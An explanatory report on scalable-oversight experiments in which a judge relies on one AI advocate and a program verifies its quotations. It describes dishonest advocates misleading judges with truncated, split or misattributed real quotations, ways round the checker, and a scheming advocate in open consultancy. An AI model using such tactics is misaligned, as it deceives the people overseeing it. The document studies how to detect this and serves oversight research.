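# Verified quotations as a check on fabricated evidence from a single AI advocate

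## The experimental setting: one advocate, one judge and a hidden text

Researchers use verified quotation as a safeguard in experiments on supervising AI systems. In the simplest of these experiments, a judge must answer a question about a text without reading it, with help from one AI system that has read it. The AI system argues for a single answer, which may be wrong, and supports it with quotations. A program checks each quotation against the text and shows the judge which ones occur there. This should prevent invented quotations from influencing the judge, but real quotations that give a false impression can still do so.

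The experiments imitate a problem that AI developers already face in a milder form. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. When a system knows much more than its raters, they can only reward what sounds right to them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe how people most want help from AI where expert human judgment is scarce or unreliable, yet need human judgment to know whether the help is any good. Research on solving this problem is called scalable oversight.

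Researchers cannot score a supervisor's verdicts on questions whose answers nobody knows, so they build a small version of the problem from questions with known answers and withhold some information from the judge.

### A story that only the advocate reads

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the text from the judge in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) adopted this design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with language models as the experts and both people and models as judges. This report calls the hidden text the *source* and the expert who argues for one assigned answer the *advocate* (the papers use "consultant").

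Both teams took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Its question writers read a long document and wrote questions with four possible answers each. Some annotators then answered with no time limit, and others after 45 seconds with the document. Khan and colleagues kept questions that every annotator without a time limit answered correctly and called unambiguous, and that fewer than half of the time-limited annotators answered correctly. Michael and colleagues also dropped questions that a sentence or two of context would settle, because a single quotation could end the argument.

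The sources are science-fiction short stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Fiction suits the experiment because the judge cannot work out the plot from general knowledge. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

The experimenters keep two of the four answers, the right one and the "best distractor", which is the wrong answer that annotators found most tempting. Chat models, which developers train to be honest, often concede when they have to defend something plainly false. A good distractor gives them passages to quote, since a long story usually contains many that seem to support it. The questions therefore favour misleading quotation more than a random sample of questions would.

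Hiding a story from the judge is a crude way to simulate an advocate's superior knowledge. Khan and colleagues had first tried a gap in ability, with GPT-4 arguing before the weaker Claude 2 on general-knowledge questions, but the arguments did not improve the judge's answers. Because the judge had the same information as the experts, it could ignore their arguments and use its own knowledge. Hiding the text forces the judge to rely on the arguments, but it also raises some doubt about what the experiments measure. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that hearing two sides helps less when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit came from retrieving evidence and not from checking arguments better. Their own judges see the whole problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI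 Models Do Not* (2026) again uses a gap in ability instead of a hidden text, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing before non-experts and less capable models. The hidden-text design is still better suited to studying quotations, because a judge who can open the source has much less need of a program to verify extracts from it.

### Consultancy step by step

The protocol with a single advocate is called *consultancy*. A session runs like this:

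1. The experimenters take a question with two answers and assign one of them to the advocate. The assigned answer is right half the time and wrong half the time.
2. The judge sees the question, both answers and which of them the advocate defends. The judge does not know whether that answer is right.
3. The advocate makes its case in its own words and may add quotations from the source.
4. The judge asks questions, the advocate responds, and the two continue to alternate.
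5. The judge gives a verdict, usually with a degree of confidence.

An *honest advocate* is assigned the right answer to defend, and a *dishonest advocate* is assigned the wrong one. The terms describe the assignment, not the model's character. Khan and colleagues recommend giving the experts on both sides of their debates identical instructions, partly because a model that is told it is defending a falsehood tends to give up.

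The two teams ran the experiment differently. Michael and colleagues used human judges throughout and mostly human advocates, many of them from New York University's debate team, with GPT-4 as advocate in a separate condition. The advocate could write 1,500 characters per turn, including up to 500 of quotation, and the judge decided when to stop. The judge received a small penalty for each extra round, because otherwise they could keep asking questions until the advocate had revealed the whole story. On average, the human advocates revealed 5.8% of it. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds and 300 words per argument. In one version of their human trials, the judge asked the questions, while in another, a language model asked them and the human judge read the finished transcript.

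Most of this work was designed to test *debate*, in which two advocates argue for opposite answers before the same judge. Consultancy, which has only one advocate, was the comparison. It is also closer to ordinary use, in which a user typically reviews one model's answer, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) keeps a single model for that reason.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, one non-expert deals with one expert whose statements the non-expert cannot trust. If raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Researchers have already documented early forms of this, such as models that repeat users' opinions back to them. Any such dishonesty is a side effect in RLHF, but in consultancy experimenters produce it on purpose in half of the sessions to see how the judge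 responds.

### What the accuracy figure hides

Let a_R be the share of questions that the judge gets right with an honest advocate, and a_W the share with a dishonest one. Khan and colleagues define judge accuracy in consultancy as the plain average, since the judge cannot know which kind of advocate is speaking:

judge accuracy = ½(a_R + a_W)

Suppose a judge hears 100 honest and 100 dishonest advocates, and decides correctly 95 times in the first group and 55 times in the second. The judge's accuracy is ½(0.95 + 0.55) = 0.75, but 45 of the 100 dishonest advocates have won. A second judge who is right 75 times in each group has the same accuracy, but only 25 dishonest advocates win. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, judges were right 74% of the time overall, while dishonest advocates deceived them in 40% of cases.

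The formula can also be written in terms of persuasion. Let w_R and w_W be the shares of sessions that honest and dishonest advocates win. Then a_R = w_R and a_W = 1 − w_W, so

judge accuracy = ½ + ½(w_R − w_W)

A judge who always or never believes the advocate scores exactly 50%. Accuracy rises above 50% only if the judge believes honest advocates more often than dishonest ones.

The usual comparison is with the *naive baseline*, the judge's accuracy when given only the question and the two answers, without an advocate or the source. It should be near 50% for an unfamiliar story. When the judge is a language model, the baseline also checks for contamination, since a model trained on the story may do well without any help.

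### Should the advocate choose its own side?

No ordinary assistant gives wrong answers half the time, and several researchers think that forcing the advocate to do so distorts the comparison with debate. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this makes consultancy too easy to beat. They argue that showing debate does better is close to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the protocols on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and they concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

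In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the advocate pick its side and training it to be as convincing as possible. If the judge finds the best case for the right answer more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, an advocate that wants its reward should argue for the truth, even if it would rather deceive, and the supervisor can adopt the side it picks. If the judge finds the two cases equally convincing, a scheming advocate can choose the wrong side every time without losing reward, whereas assigning sides at random would leave the judge at 50% accuracy. Roger replies that a supervisor who knew the cases were equally convincing could toss a coin instead of using the AI. A commenter on the post was more concerned, because a judge without expertise may find a proof that √3 is rational as plausible as a proof that it is irrational, and a schemer will deceive the judge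 whenever such a case arises.

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without the training. They kept only sessions where the assigned answer matched the advocate model's answer to a direct question. On tasks with a hidden article, the model chose correctly 88% of the time. Judges did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong.

An average over such sessions is a poor measure of oversight. If the advocate is right 88% of the time, a judge who believes everything scores 88%. Of the two judges in the example above, the first would score 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.55, or about 90%. The second, who is much harder to fool, would score 75%, well below the judge who believes everything. Sudhir and colleagues make the same objection with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the advocate. With today's fairly truthful models, OpenTrust would score higher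 than real protocols even though it provides no oversight.

They therefore reject both averages and propose the *agent score difference*. This is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the right answer after hearing an advocate for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing an advocate for that answer. It measures how much better an advocate does by telling the truth. The difference is about 0.75 for the first judge, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, and about 1.10 for the second, with 0.75 and 0.25, even though the average is the same for both.

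In the comments under Roger's post, one of the researchers behind the original consultancy experiments defended the even split. It was meant to measure how much useful information a judge gets from a procedure, not to obtain answers in practice. If the advocate is right 90% of the time, a judge who simply defers to it will also be right 90% of the time, and differences between procedures become hard to see. Supervisors who concentrate on the cases where a system errs would also move back towards an even split. Roger accepted this as a reason to use ordinary consultancy for what he called debugging.

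The defence of forced assignment seems right for the question of what quotations can prevent. The quantity of interest is a_W, and forced assignment supplies as many dishonest sessions as honest ones, which, as Recchia and colleagues note, gives experiments equal statistical power on both. It exaggerates how often an advocate misleads, but it does not clearly exaggerate how well the advocate does so. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against wrong answers the advocate had chosen than against assigned ones, probably because the questions an advocate gets wrong are harder than average. Models trained for honesty may also argue less persuasively when assigned a wrong answer. Forced assignment also leaves out a bias that Recchia and colleagues set out to study, which is the tendency to trust a system known to be usually right. A judge who expects a lie half the time has more reason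 to be suspicious than most users of an AI system do, so a_W in these experiments may well be too optimistic.

### Why fabrication comes first

If nothing checks its quotations, a dishonest advocate can invent them. Khan and colleagues print a debater's argument that Corrigan, the narrator of one story, does not regard a man named Gorb as a hero. The debater quotes Corrigan's curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." An opponent could reply by inventing a closing scene, in the style of the original, in which Corrigan thanks Gorb for saving his life. A judge who has not read the story cannot tell which passage is real. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, the dishonest side could "create an alternative narrative" in which its answer is correct.

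Questions from the judge would not help much, because an advocate who invents evidence can invent more to answer each one. If a dishonest advocate can match anything an honest one would produce, the judge learns nothing from the conversation about which answer is right and can do no better than the naive baseline. An advocate limited to real passages has a harder job, since the story may not contain the passage it needs. Both teams therefore used software to mark the quotations that match the source, and Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only those.

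## How a quotation is checked and what the judge is told

The program that marks quotations is short and only compares strings of characters. It does not use a language model, so the advocate's arguments cannot affect whether it accepts a passage, but it also does not assess what the passage means.

### The matching procedure

In the version that Khan and colleagues built, a quotation goes through these steps:

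1. The advocate writes its argument and puts a pair of quote tags (labels that software can recognise) around each passage that it presents as a quotation.
2. The program strips the punctuation from the passage and from the story, and changes every capital letter in both to lower case.
3. It searches the story for the whole passage as one unbroken string.
4. If it finds the string, it replaces the advocate's tags with tags named v_quote, for "verified". If it does not, it uses tags named u_quote, for "unverified".
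5. It skips everything outside the tags. A passage in ordinary quotation marks stays exactly as the advocate wrote it.

Each quotation is checked after the advocate finishes its argument, and tags showing the result appear in the transcript for the next round. An advocate whose quotation failed can see this and copy the passage correctly in its next argument. Language-model judges read the tags directly, while human judges see verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

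In their instructions to the advocate, Khan and colleagues explain the tags, call verified quotations "crucial" and warn that it will lose points for unverified ones. They advise it to choose quotations that support its own answer more than the other one, and add that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". They also describe the program to the advocate as "an external fact checker", which overstates what it does. The program checks only whether the quoted words appear in the text, not whether a claim is true.

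The marks can influence an argument before any judge reads it. Some experiments use *best-of-N* sampling, in which the advocate writes N arguments and a second model picks the most persuasive one. The program marks the quotations in every argument before the second model chooses. Like the judge, this model has not read the story, and it receives the same warning about unverified quotations. In another set-up, a critic model that has read the story reviews a draft, points out the quotations that failed and suggests better ones, and the advocate then rewrites its argument. The critic can misquote the story too, which Khan and colleagues list as a problem still to fix.

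Both methods increased the average number of verified quotations per debate in every model family analysed. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater, used mostly verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often produced quotations that were fake or bore little resemblance to the text. Marking quotations as "unverified" therefore seems to discourage fabrication as well as expose it. However, these counts come from debates, where an opponent can also attack a false quotation, so a lone advocate may be less careful.

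### One sentence, four quotations

Suppose a story contains the sentence "Mara trusted the captain, when he was not drunk." The captain is drunk when the ship comes in to land, and the judge must decide whether Mara trusts him to land it. The program lowercases the sentence and removes its punctuation, leaving "mara trusted the captain when he was not drunk", and compares the advocate's quotations with the result.

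| What the advocate writes | Result of the check | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| "Mara trusted the captain, when he was not drunk", in quote tags | Match | A verified quotation |
| "Mara trusted the captain, whenever he was not drunk", in quote tags | No match | An unverified quotation |
| The exact sentence, in ordinary quotation marks only | No check | A passage with no mark, which the judge should treat as unverified |
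| "Mara trusted the captain", in quote tags | Match | A verified quotation |

An honest advocate loses credit for good evidence if it writes "whenever" or forgets the tags, while a dishonest one gets full credit for a quotation that stops after "captain" and leaves out the condition the answer depends on.

The program catches an advocate who removes the "not" and quotes the rest, because the words "when he was drunk" do not occur in the story. It also catches an advocate who replaces the "not" with an ellipsis, because it strips the dots and searches for the words on either side as one continuous phrase, which the story does not contain. An advocate can get around this by putting each half in its own pair of tags. Both halves then pass, and the marks do not show the judge how far apart the halves were in the story or which came first.

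The software sometimes cuts a quotation short without the advocate intending it. Khan and colleagues reject arguments that are too long, but if they run out of acceptable ones, they shorten a long one to fit. If the cut falls in the middle of a quotation, their program adds a closing tag so that it can check what remains. The program prints a notice at the end that the argument has been shortened, but the fragment can still pass as a verified quotation.

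Stripping the punctuation lets a quotation match despite trivial copying errors, but it also removes differences that matter. "The captain is dead?" and "The captain is dead." become the same string. A character's lie and the same words from the narrator also become identical, because the quotation marks around speech disappear. Depending on how the programmers write the search, it may also ignore where words begin and end, so "able to land the ship" would match a story that contains "unable to land the ship".

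### Other ways of marking the source

Michael and colleagues call their marked passages "certified quotes" and highlight them in yellow, which Khan and colleagues later used for quotations that failed the check. Their judges also see a panel beside the transcript that lists the certified passages in the order they occur in the story. If an advocate quotes a threat as the reason for a murder, the panel can show that the threat comes after the murder in the text, but not what happens in between.

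The two designs also limit quotation differently. Michael and colleagues let the advocate quote 500 characters per turn, twice the allowance of a single debater, so that a round of consultancy and a round of debate can reveal the same amount of the story, at most 1.8% on average. Khan and colleagues limit only the total length of an argument. Their advocate aims for about 200 words and can use as many of them as it likes for quotation. A separate quota keeps the judge from reading too much of the source, but it also gives the advocate a plausible excuse to stop quoting before a sentence that hurts its case.

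Kenton and colleagues adapted the system for articles as well as stories, and found that models took the word "quote" to mean a line spoken by a character. On stories, the models often returned dialogue when a descriptive passage would have served better, and on articles without characters they failed to extract anything. Renaming the tags "passage" fixed this. The check is otherwise much the same, and the marks again appear in later rounds. Kenton and colleagues describe the check in one place as a search for a substring, which is any continuous run of characters in the text, and in another as a regular expression, a search pattern that programmers can make strict or tolerant.

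Kenton and colleagues used the tool for only three of their nine tasks, in which the hidden text was a story, a Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of the answer to a difficult science question. The other six have no source to quote, so their instructions do not mention passages. The tool needs a fixed text that both sides accept as the authority, and they doubt that people supervising much more capable AI systems will have one. Khan and colleagues note that a model may also be unable to cite a particular document for knowledge it absorbed in training.

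Both teams trace the tags to Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 update on Anthropic's debate research. According to Khan and colleagues, he trained debaters by reinforcement learning, used no human judges and gave each debater a single turn. A debater with one turn could not correct a failed quotation in a later round, so a copying error would do more harm than in a three-round consultancy.

### Exact and approximate matching

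A program that requires an exact match will reject some accurate quotations because of a typing error or a modernised spelling. It can instead accept any quotation that is similar enough to the source. A common measure of similarity uses *n-grams*, which are sequences of n consecutive words. The program calculates what share of the quotation's n-grams also occur in the source, and accepts the quotation if that share is above a threshold.

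The sentence about Mara shows what can go wrong, using three-word sequences as an example. The harmless misquotation "Mara trusted the captain whenever he was not drunk" has seven such sequences. The three that contain "whenever" do not occur in the story, so the quotation scores four out of seven, or 57%. If the advocate instead deletes "not", the quotation becomes "Mara trusted the captain when he was drunk", the opposite of what the story says. Only one of its six sequences, "he was drunk", is missing from the story, so it scores five out of six, or 83%. If the threshold is low enough for the harmless misquotation to pass, the reversed one passes too.

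Longer sequences or a special rule for words such as "not" would help in this case, but similar wording is a poor guide to similar meaning, and a dishonest advocate could search for changes that the rule does not cover. Khan and colleagues use approximate matching only where a mistake cannot mislead a judge. When they count fake quotations in finished debates, they include only those longer than seven words that share no n-gram with the story. This cautious definition may miss an invented passage that borrows a phrase or two from the text. They also use n-gram similarity when shortening stories for training, to keep the passages that human debaters had quoted.

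Exact matching seems the better choice for a safeguard against fabrication. Most of its errors hurt advocates who have real evidence, and those advocates can correct the errors by copying the passage again. Approximate matching can mark words as "verified" when the source does not contain them, and the judge has no way to discover this. The damage from wrongly rejected quotations appears to be small. Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges in their main trials and recorded the causes, allowing more than one per verdict. Unverified quotations from the honest side contributed to 3% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy and none in debate.

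### What a match leaves open

A match establishes that the source contains these words in this order, but not who says them. In one of Khan and colleagues' debates, the question is what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator are both visitors from other planets. Paul is looking for a source of meat, while the narrator is looking for places to send tourists who enjoy watching wars. The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's explanation and attributed it to Paul. The opponent pointed out the error twice. The judge noticed that neither side had produced a verified "said Paul", but still chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence, reasoning that the explanation was "already fully highlighted as a quote".

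The highlighting was correct, since the words are in the story. The judge used the highlighting as evidence for the attribution, which the program had not checked. Khan and colleagues blame the honest debater for choosing a poor extract and repeating it, and a better extract might well have settled the question. A lone advocate would have had no opponent to object at all.

The judge also relies on the advocate to describe a passage's setting. In another debate, the wrong answer was that a boy named Eddie teaches his friend Teena about isotopes on their hike. The dishonest debater supported it by quoting Eddie's explanation of how scientists make radioactive materials, but Eddie gives it at dinner, after the hike. The opponent supplied this context, and the judge chose correctly. A panel of quotations in story order, like the one Michael and colleagues provide, would probably have helped a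 judge who heard only the dishonest debater, provided that the debater also quoted something from the end of the hike.

A match also does not show that the quotation is complete, as the fragment about Mara illustrates, or that it supports the claim beside it. When a judge asked for proof that a senator had "chewed out" a character named Conners, the advocate could offer only a line about a senator's secretary. The judge was not convinced, but had to notice the gap without help from the quotation check.

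### The judge's instructions

Khan and colleagues explain the marks to the model that judges a consultancy and tell it not to trust unverified quotations or passages that appear only in quotation marks. They repeat the warning about unverified quotations just before asking for a verdict. They also ask the judge to consider, in a private reasoning step, whether it can trust the advocate's arguments "based on verified quotes".

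When the judge also asks questions, its instructions suggest that it point out any unverified quotation, ask about whatever seems most suspicious and try to expose inconsistencies. This gives the judge a reason to challenge an invented passage during the conversation, while the advocate still has to respond.

The explicit warnings about quotations cover only those that failed the check or never went through it. Nothing reminds the judge that a real passage can mislead, and the wording of the reasoning step may encourage it to trust an argument because the quotations in it are verified. In debate, the instructions partly make up for this by telling advocates that they earn points for exposing an opponent's misleading quotations. The consultancy instructions have no such line because there is no opponent, so the judge gets the least help with real but misleading quotations in the protocol where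 it most needs a warning about them.

### Model judges that ignored the marks

Khan and colleagues found that telling model judges what the tags meant was not enough at first, because the judges sometimes still believed unverified quotations. They call this *sycophancy*, though researchers more often use the word for a model's tendency to agree with its user. They list it as one of four biases in their model judges, along with overconfidence and preferences for longer arguments and for answers in a certain position.

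To test whether the judge pays attention to verification tags, the researchers altered them in debates on 150 questions. They either removed the tags from one debater's quotations or changed "verified" to "unverified", separately for the honest and the dishonest debater. The wording of the quotations stayed the same, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the tags. A judge who pays attention to the tags should do better when the dishonest debater's quotations lose their verified status, and worse when the honest debater's do.

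With the early instructions, the judge's accuracy hardly changed however Khan and colleagues labelled the quotations. The judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones, so a debater could have invented evidence without penalty. Khan and colleagues then explained the quotation system more explicitly and added advice about it to the judge's reasoning step. With these changes, accuracy was high when they relabelled the dishonest debater's quotations as unverified and low when they did the same to the honest debater's.

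This is good evidence that the revised judge responds to the marks. It also means that the judge will discount an honest debater's accurate quotations if they are mislabelled, which is another reason the check should be reliable. But the result comes from debates in which one side's quotations kept their verified marks and the other side's lost them. In a consultancy, the judge sees quotations from only one advocate. If none are verified, the judge must decide whether the advocate is lying or copying carelessly. Khan and colleagues also present the new instructions as a way to reduce the bias, not eliminate it.

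It is unclear how well the remedy works for other judges. Part of it depends on the reasoning step, and Kenton and colleagues normally ask their judges to answer without one. When they added one, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. They suspect that weaker judges who reason for themselves pay less attention to the advocates' better reasoning. Their comparison measured overall accuracy, not attention to the marks, so it does not contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that a reasoning step also has drawbacks. Khan and colleagues similarly found that some changes to the advocates' instructions worked for Claude models but not for GPT models. Both teams used models from 2023 and early 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions more reliably. Anyone who relies on a model judge can easily repeat the relabelling test, which needs only existing transcripts and a change of tags.

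### How much human judges rely on quotations

Human judges needed less encouragement to look at the evidence. Partway through their trials, Khan and colleagues sent a questionnaire to their 21 human judges, and 16 replied. Of these, 13 (81%) said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. The figure covers all quotations, not only verified ones, and is based on the judges' own accounts of their habits. The judges had also just finished a batch of only debates, although earlier batches had included consultancies.

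Checking quotations protects a judge only if the judge insists on them, and the judge did not always do so. Khan and colleagues concluded that in 14% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had gone along with a dishonest advocate who offered no plausible evidence.

Other judges seem to have put too much weight on quotations. In one consultancy, the question was how an agency in a story prevents crime. The honest advocate answered with a long list of methods and a quotation for nearly every one. The human judge accepted the answer with 95% confidence, the highest the system allowed, citing a "multitude of direct quotes" that appeared to support it. The verdict was correct, but the same reasoning would have favoured a dishonest advocate with an equally long list.

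How much confidence a verified quotation deserves depends on how easily an advocate for the wrong answer could have found one like it. Suppose that honest advocates can find a real passage that seems to support their answer in 95% of cases, and dishonest advocates can do so in 80%. A judge who starts at 50% and then sees such a passage should move to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

The numbers are invented, but the two rates may well be close when wrong answers are as tempting as those in these experiments. If dishonest advocates could find such a passage in only 10% of cases, the same calculation would give about 90%. The mark is equally accurate in both situations. A second or third quotation may not add much either, because a story with one passage supporting a wrong answer will often contain several.

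## How much verified quotation helps the judge

How much quotations help depends on how judges use them. Researchers can measure the benefit by comparing verdicts with and without quotations. Most of the results come from models of 2023 and 2024. Today's models are much stronger as both advocates and judges, so the accuracies below may not hold for them.

### Quotations, arguments or both

Khan and colleagues ran the most direct test. GPT-4-Turbo played both advocate and judge, with best-of-16 sampling for the advocate, in three versions of the task:

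- Quotations only: the advocate can present passages from the story but cannot add an argument.
- Arguments only: the advocate makes its case in its own words and cannot quote.
- Both: the advocate argues and quotes, as in the main experiments.

The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The order was the same in consultancy and debate. Arguments alone probably did worst because an advocate who does not have to quote can freely invent evidence.

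Quotations did better without arguments, which is more surprising because an honest advocate also loses the chance to explain its evidence. Khan and colleagues conclude that free text of any kind helps the dishonest side. In the debate about Tangier in the previous section, for example, the dishonest debater needed a sentence of its own to attribute the narrator's explanation to Paul. Without that sentence, the judge would have seen a speech by an unknown speaker, which is much weaker evidence about Paul.

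They kept the arguments in their main experiments anyway, because that format is more natural for people and closer to how they use language models. The three-way test used only a model judge, so it is unclear whether people would also do better with bare extracts. A human judge might struggle to understand a few passages from a long story without any account of the plot.

The result also doesn't show whether the arguments affected honest or dishonest advocates, since accuracy in consultancy rises if honest advocates win more often or if dishonest ones win less often. Khan and colleagues describe the quotations-only result as a strong benefit to the side with the correct answer. In debate, a benefit to that side also means that the dishonest side wins less often, but in consultancy the judge has become harder to deceive only if dishonest advocates win less often.

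The amount of quoted text may also matter. If the advocate still aimed for about 200 words when it could only quote, it could fill all of them with passages from the story. The judge would then see more of the source, and some of the improvement would come from that rather than from the absence of arguments.

### Quotations and marks arrive together

The arguments-only version removes both the quotations and the verification marks. In the other two versions, the advocate can quote and the program marks its quotations. Because no version allows quotations without the marks, the test measures the combined effect of quoting and checking.

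Two explanations fit the result. GPT-4-Turbo may rarely have invented quotations, in which case the judge would have done just as well with unmarked ones. The improvement over arguments alone would then come from showing the judge passages from the story, not from the check. Or, without the check, the dishonest advocate might have invented whatever quotations it needed. Unmarked quotations would then have been no better than arguments alone, and the check would account for the whole improvement.

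This test shows that quotations matter more than arguments when a program checks the quotations, but it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the checking. Kenton and colleagues therefore go further than the evidence allows when they say it suggests that quote verification, not argumentation, contributes most to the judge's accuracy.

More quotation doesn't always go with better verdicts, either. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 80% of the time with GPT-4 as the advocate and 74% with a human advocate. But GPT-4 quoted less than half as densely, and 26% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2% for the human advocates. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and Michael and colleagues attribute at least part of it to GPT-4 being much worse at arguing convincingly for the wrong answer. A judge may therefore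 do better with a clumsy advocate who quotes little than with a skilled one who quotes a lot, even when software checks the quotations of both.

### The gain over guessing

In the main experiments by Khan and colleagues, consultancy with verified quotations gave these results:

| Judge | Naive baseline | Consultancy | Gain | Honest advocates' lead in sessions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 6 points | 8 points |
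| Human | 60% | 78% | 18 points | 56 points |

The last column follows from the formula for judge accuracy in the first section, since the lead, w_R − w_W, equals twice the accuracy, minus one. Honest advocates persuaded the model judge only eight percentage points more often than dishonest ones. So if honest advocates won at least half of their sessions, dishonest ones won at least 42% of theirs, even though the program checked every tagged quotation.

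Human judges were much better at telling honest advocates from dishonest ones, but they were still wrong in 22% of consultancies. If all of these errors had come from believing dishonest advocates, those advocates would have won 44% of the time. The true figure must be lower because judges also doubted some honest advocates, but Khan and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the dishonest ones.

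Another way to see what remains is to compare these judges with ones who can read the story. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it had the text. The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance between the naive baseline and this upper limit that a protocol covers:

(protocol accuracy − naive baseline) ÷ (accuracy with the text − naive baseline)

For the model judge, this is (54 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), or about 13%. Khan and colleagues did not give their human judges the stories. They cite 89% accuracy on QuALITY's hard questions for people who had read the texts, and they expect such readers to find their own, more strictly selected questions easier. Using the 89% figure, human judges recovered at most (78 − 60) ÷ (89 − 60), or about 62%.

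Both gains are imprecise. Khan and colleagues ran their model judges on the 47 questions from the human trial and on a larger set of 400. With 47 questions and two sessions for each, an accuracy near 54% has a standard error of about five points, so chance could easily produce a six-point lead. With 400 questions, the standard error would be about two points. Khan and colleagues report that every protocol beat the naive baseline, though consultancy did so only narrowly.

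The human comparison has a different problem, because its two figures come from different questions. Judges answered 47 questions with help from an advocate or two debaters, while the naive baseline came from a separate batch of 24. People cannot answer a question naively after reading a transcript about it, and Khan and colleagues never reused a story with the same judges. But batches vary in difficulty, and in a batch of 24, one question that everyone guesses correctly, instead of the usual half, raises the average by two points. The 60% baseline is above chance, probably because some right answers sounded more plausible. An 18-point gain is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but its exact size is uncertain.

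The human judges were also selected and trained, unlike ordinary users. Khan and colleagues trained 30 paid workers and kept the 21 whose answers agreed most with the group and whose explanations were well written. These judges then practised assigning probabilities to their answers. They had also judged several batches of transcripts before the main trial.

Less favourable conditions can remove the gain. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people assess factual claims about COVID-19, on which many already had opinions. Their accuracy was 61.4% before consultancy and 60.0% after it, and consultancy tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right. The judges of the science-fiction stories had no such opinions, which may be one reason an advocate helped them more.

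### What deserves the credit

None of these gains measures the effect of verification alone. A judge in consultancy has an advocate's account of the story, real passages from it, marks showing that those passages are verified, and answers to the judge's questions. A naive judge has none of these, and any of them could explain why the judge in consultancy does better.

The judge's questions may well contribute to its accuracy. Khan and colleagues ran consultancies of up to six rounds with model judges, and accuracy rose over the rounds. Both honest and dishonest advocates became less persuasive, perhaps because a judge who asks more questions agrees less readily. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they shortened their consultancies from three rounds to one, so the benefit may depend on the models or the questions.

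Verification can also be worth more than the judge's gain over the baseline, because a judge who hears an advocate can do worse than one who guesses. If dishonest advocates could invent better evidence than honest ones can find, they would win more often, and accuracy would fall below 50%. Suppose the model judge would score only 45% without verification. Verification would then be worth nine points, although the judge ends up only six points above the baseline. If the judge would have scored 54% without verification, it would be worth nothing in that setting.

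The results do establish that a working quotation check was not enough to make a model of that period a reliable judge. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy in consultancy hardly improved with more capable judges, while accuracy with the full text rose, so consultancy recovered a smaller share of the gap. Asking GPT-4-Turbo for several verdicts and taking the majority lowered accuracy by up to half a point, which suggests that its mistakes were not random errors that would cancel out over repeated attempts. Keeping only its most confident verdicts did not solve the problem either, because the model was often very confident when it was wrong.

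More recent work also suggests that capable judges still need the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), models decided whether a text supported each of 1,100 claims. A frontier model that could not see the text scored 0.119 lower in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims) than a mid-tier model that could. The experiment had no advocate and no quotation check, so it does not show how a new model would perform in consultancy. But it gives some reason to doubt that a better judge alone would close the gap.

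### Tasks with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tried consultancy on a wider range of questions. Their advocate was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks had a hidden text and marked passages, five had only a question and two answers, and one had a question, two answers and images that the judge could see.

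On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge was most accurate when it could read the text itself. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. In their summary of these results, Kenton and colleagues name debate, not consultancy, as the protocol that beat the judge's unaided answers, though debate did not help Gemma 7B.

When no text was hidden from the judge, an advocate could make the judge less accurate. On the task with images, judges were significantly less accurate with consultancy than alone. On the five text-only tasks, debate again led to higher accuracy than consultancy, but Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more accurate alone than with debate. This implies that consultancy also made both judges less accurate than they were alone. A capable judge can often answer a general-knowledge or arithmetic question unaided, and an advocate that argues for the wrong answer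 half the time may persuade it to give up the right one.

Any advantage that consultancy has on the tasks with a hidden text cannot be attributed to the marked passages, because these tasks differ from the others in too many other ways. A judge who has not read a science-fiction story knows almost nothing about the answer, so even a biased advocate has a lot to add. On the other tasks, the judge starts with all the information that the advocate has. The subjects and difficulty of the questions also differ. For most tasks, Kenton and colleagues paired the right answer with a random wrong one, but for the stories they kept the tempting wrong answers that annotators had chosen, which are easier to defend.

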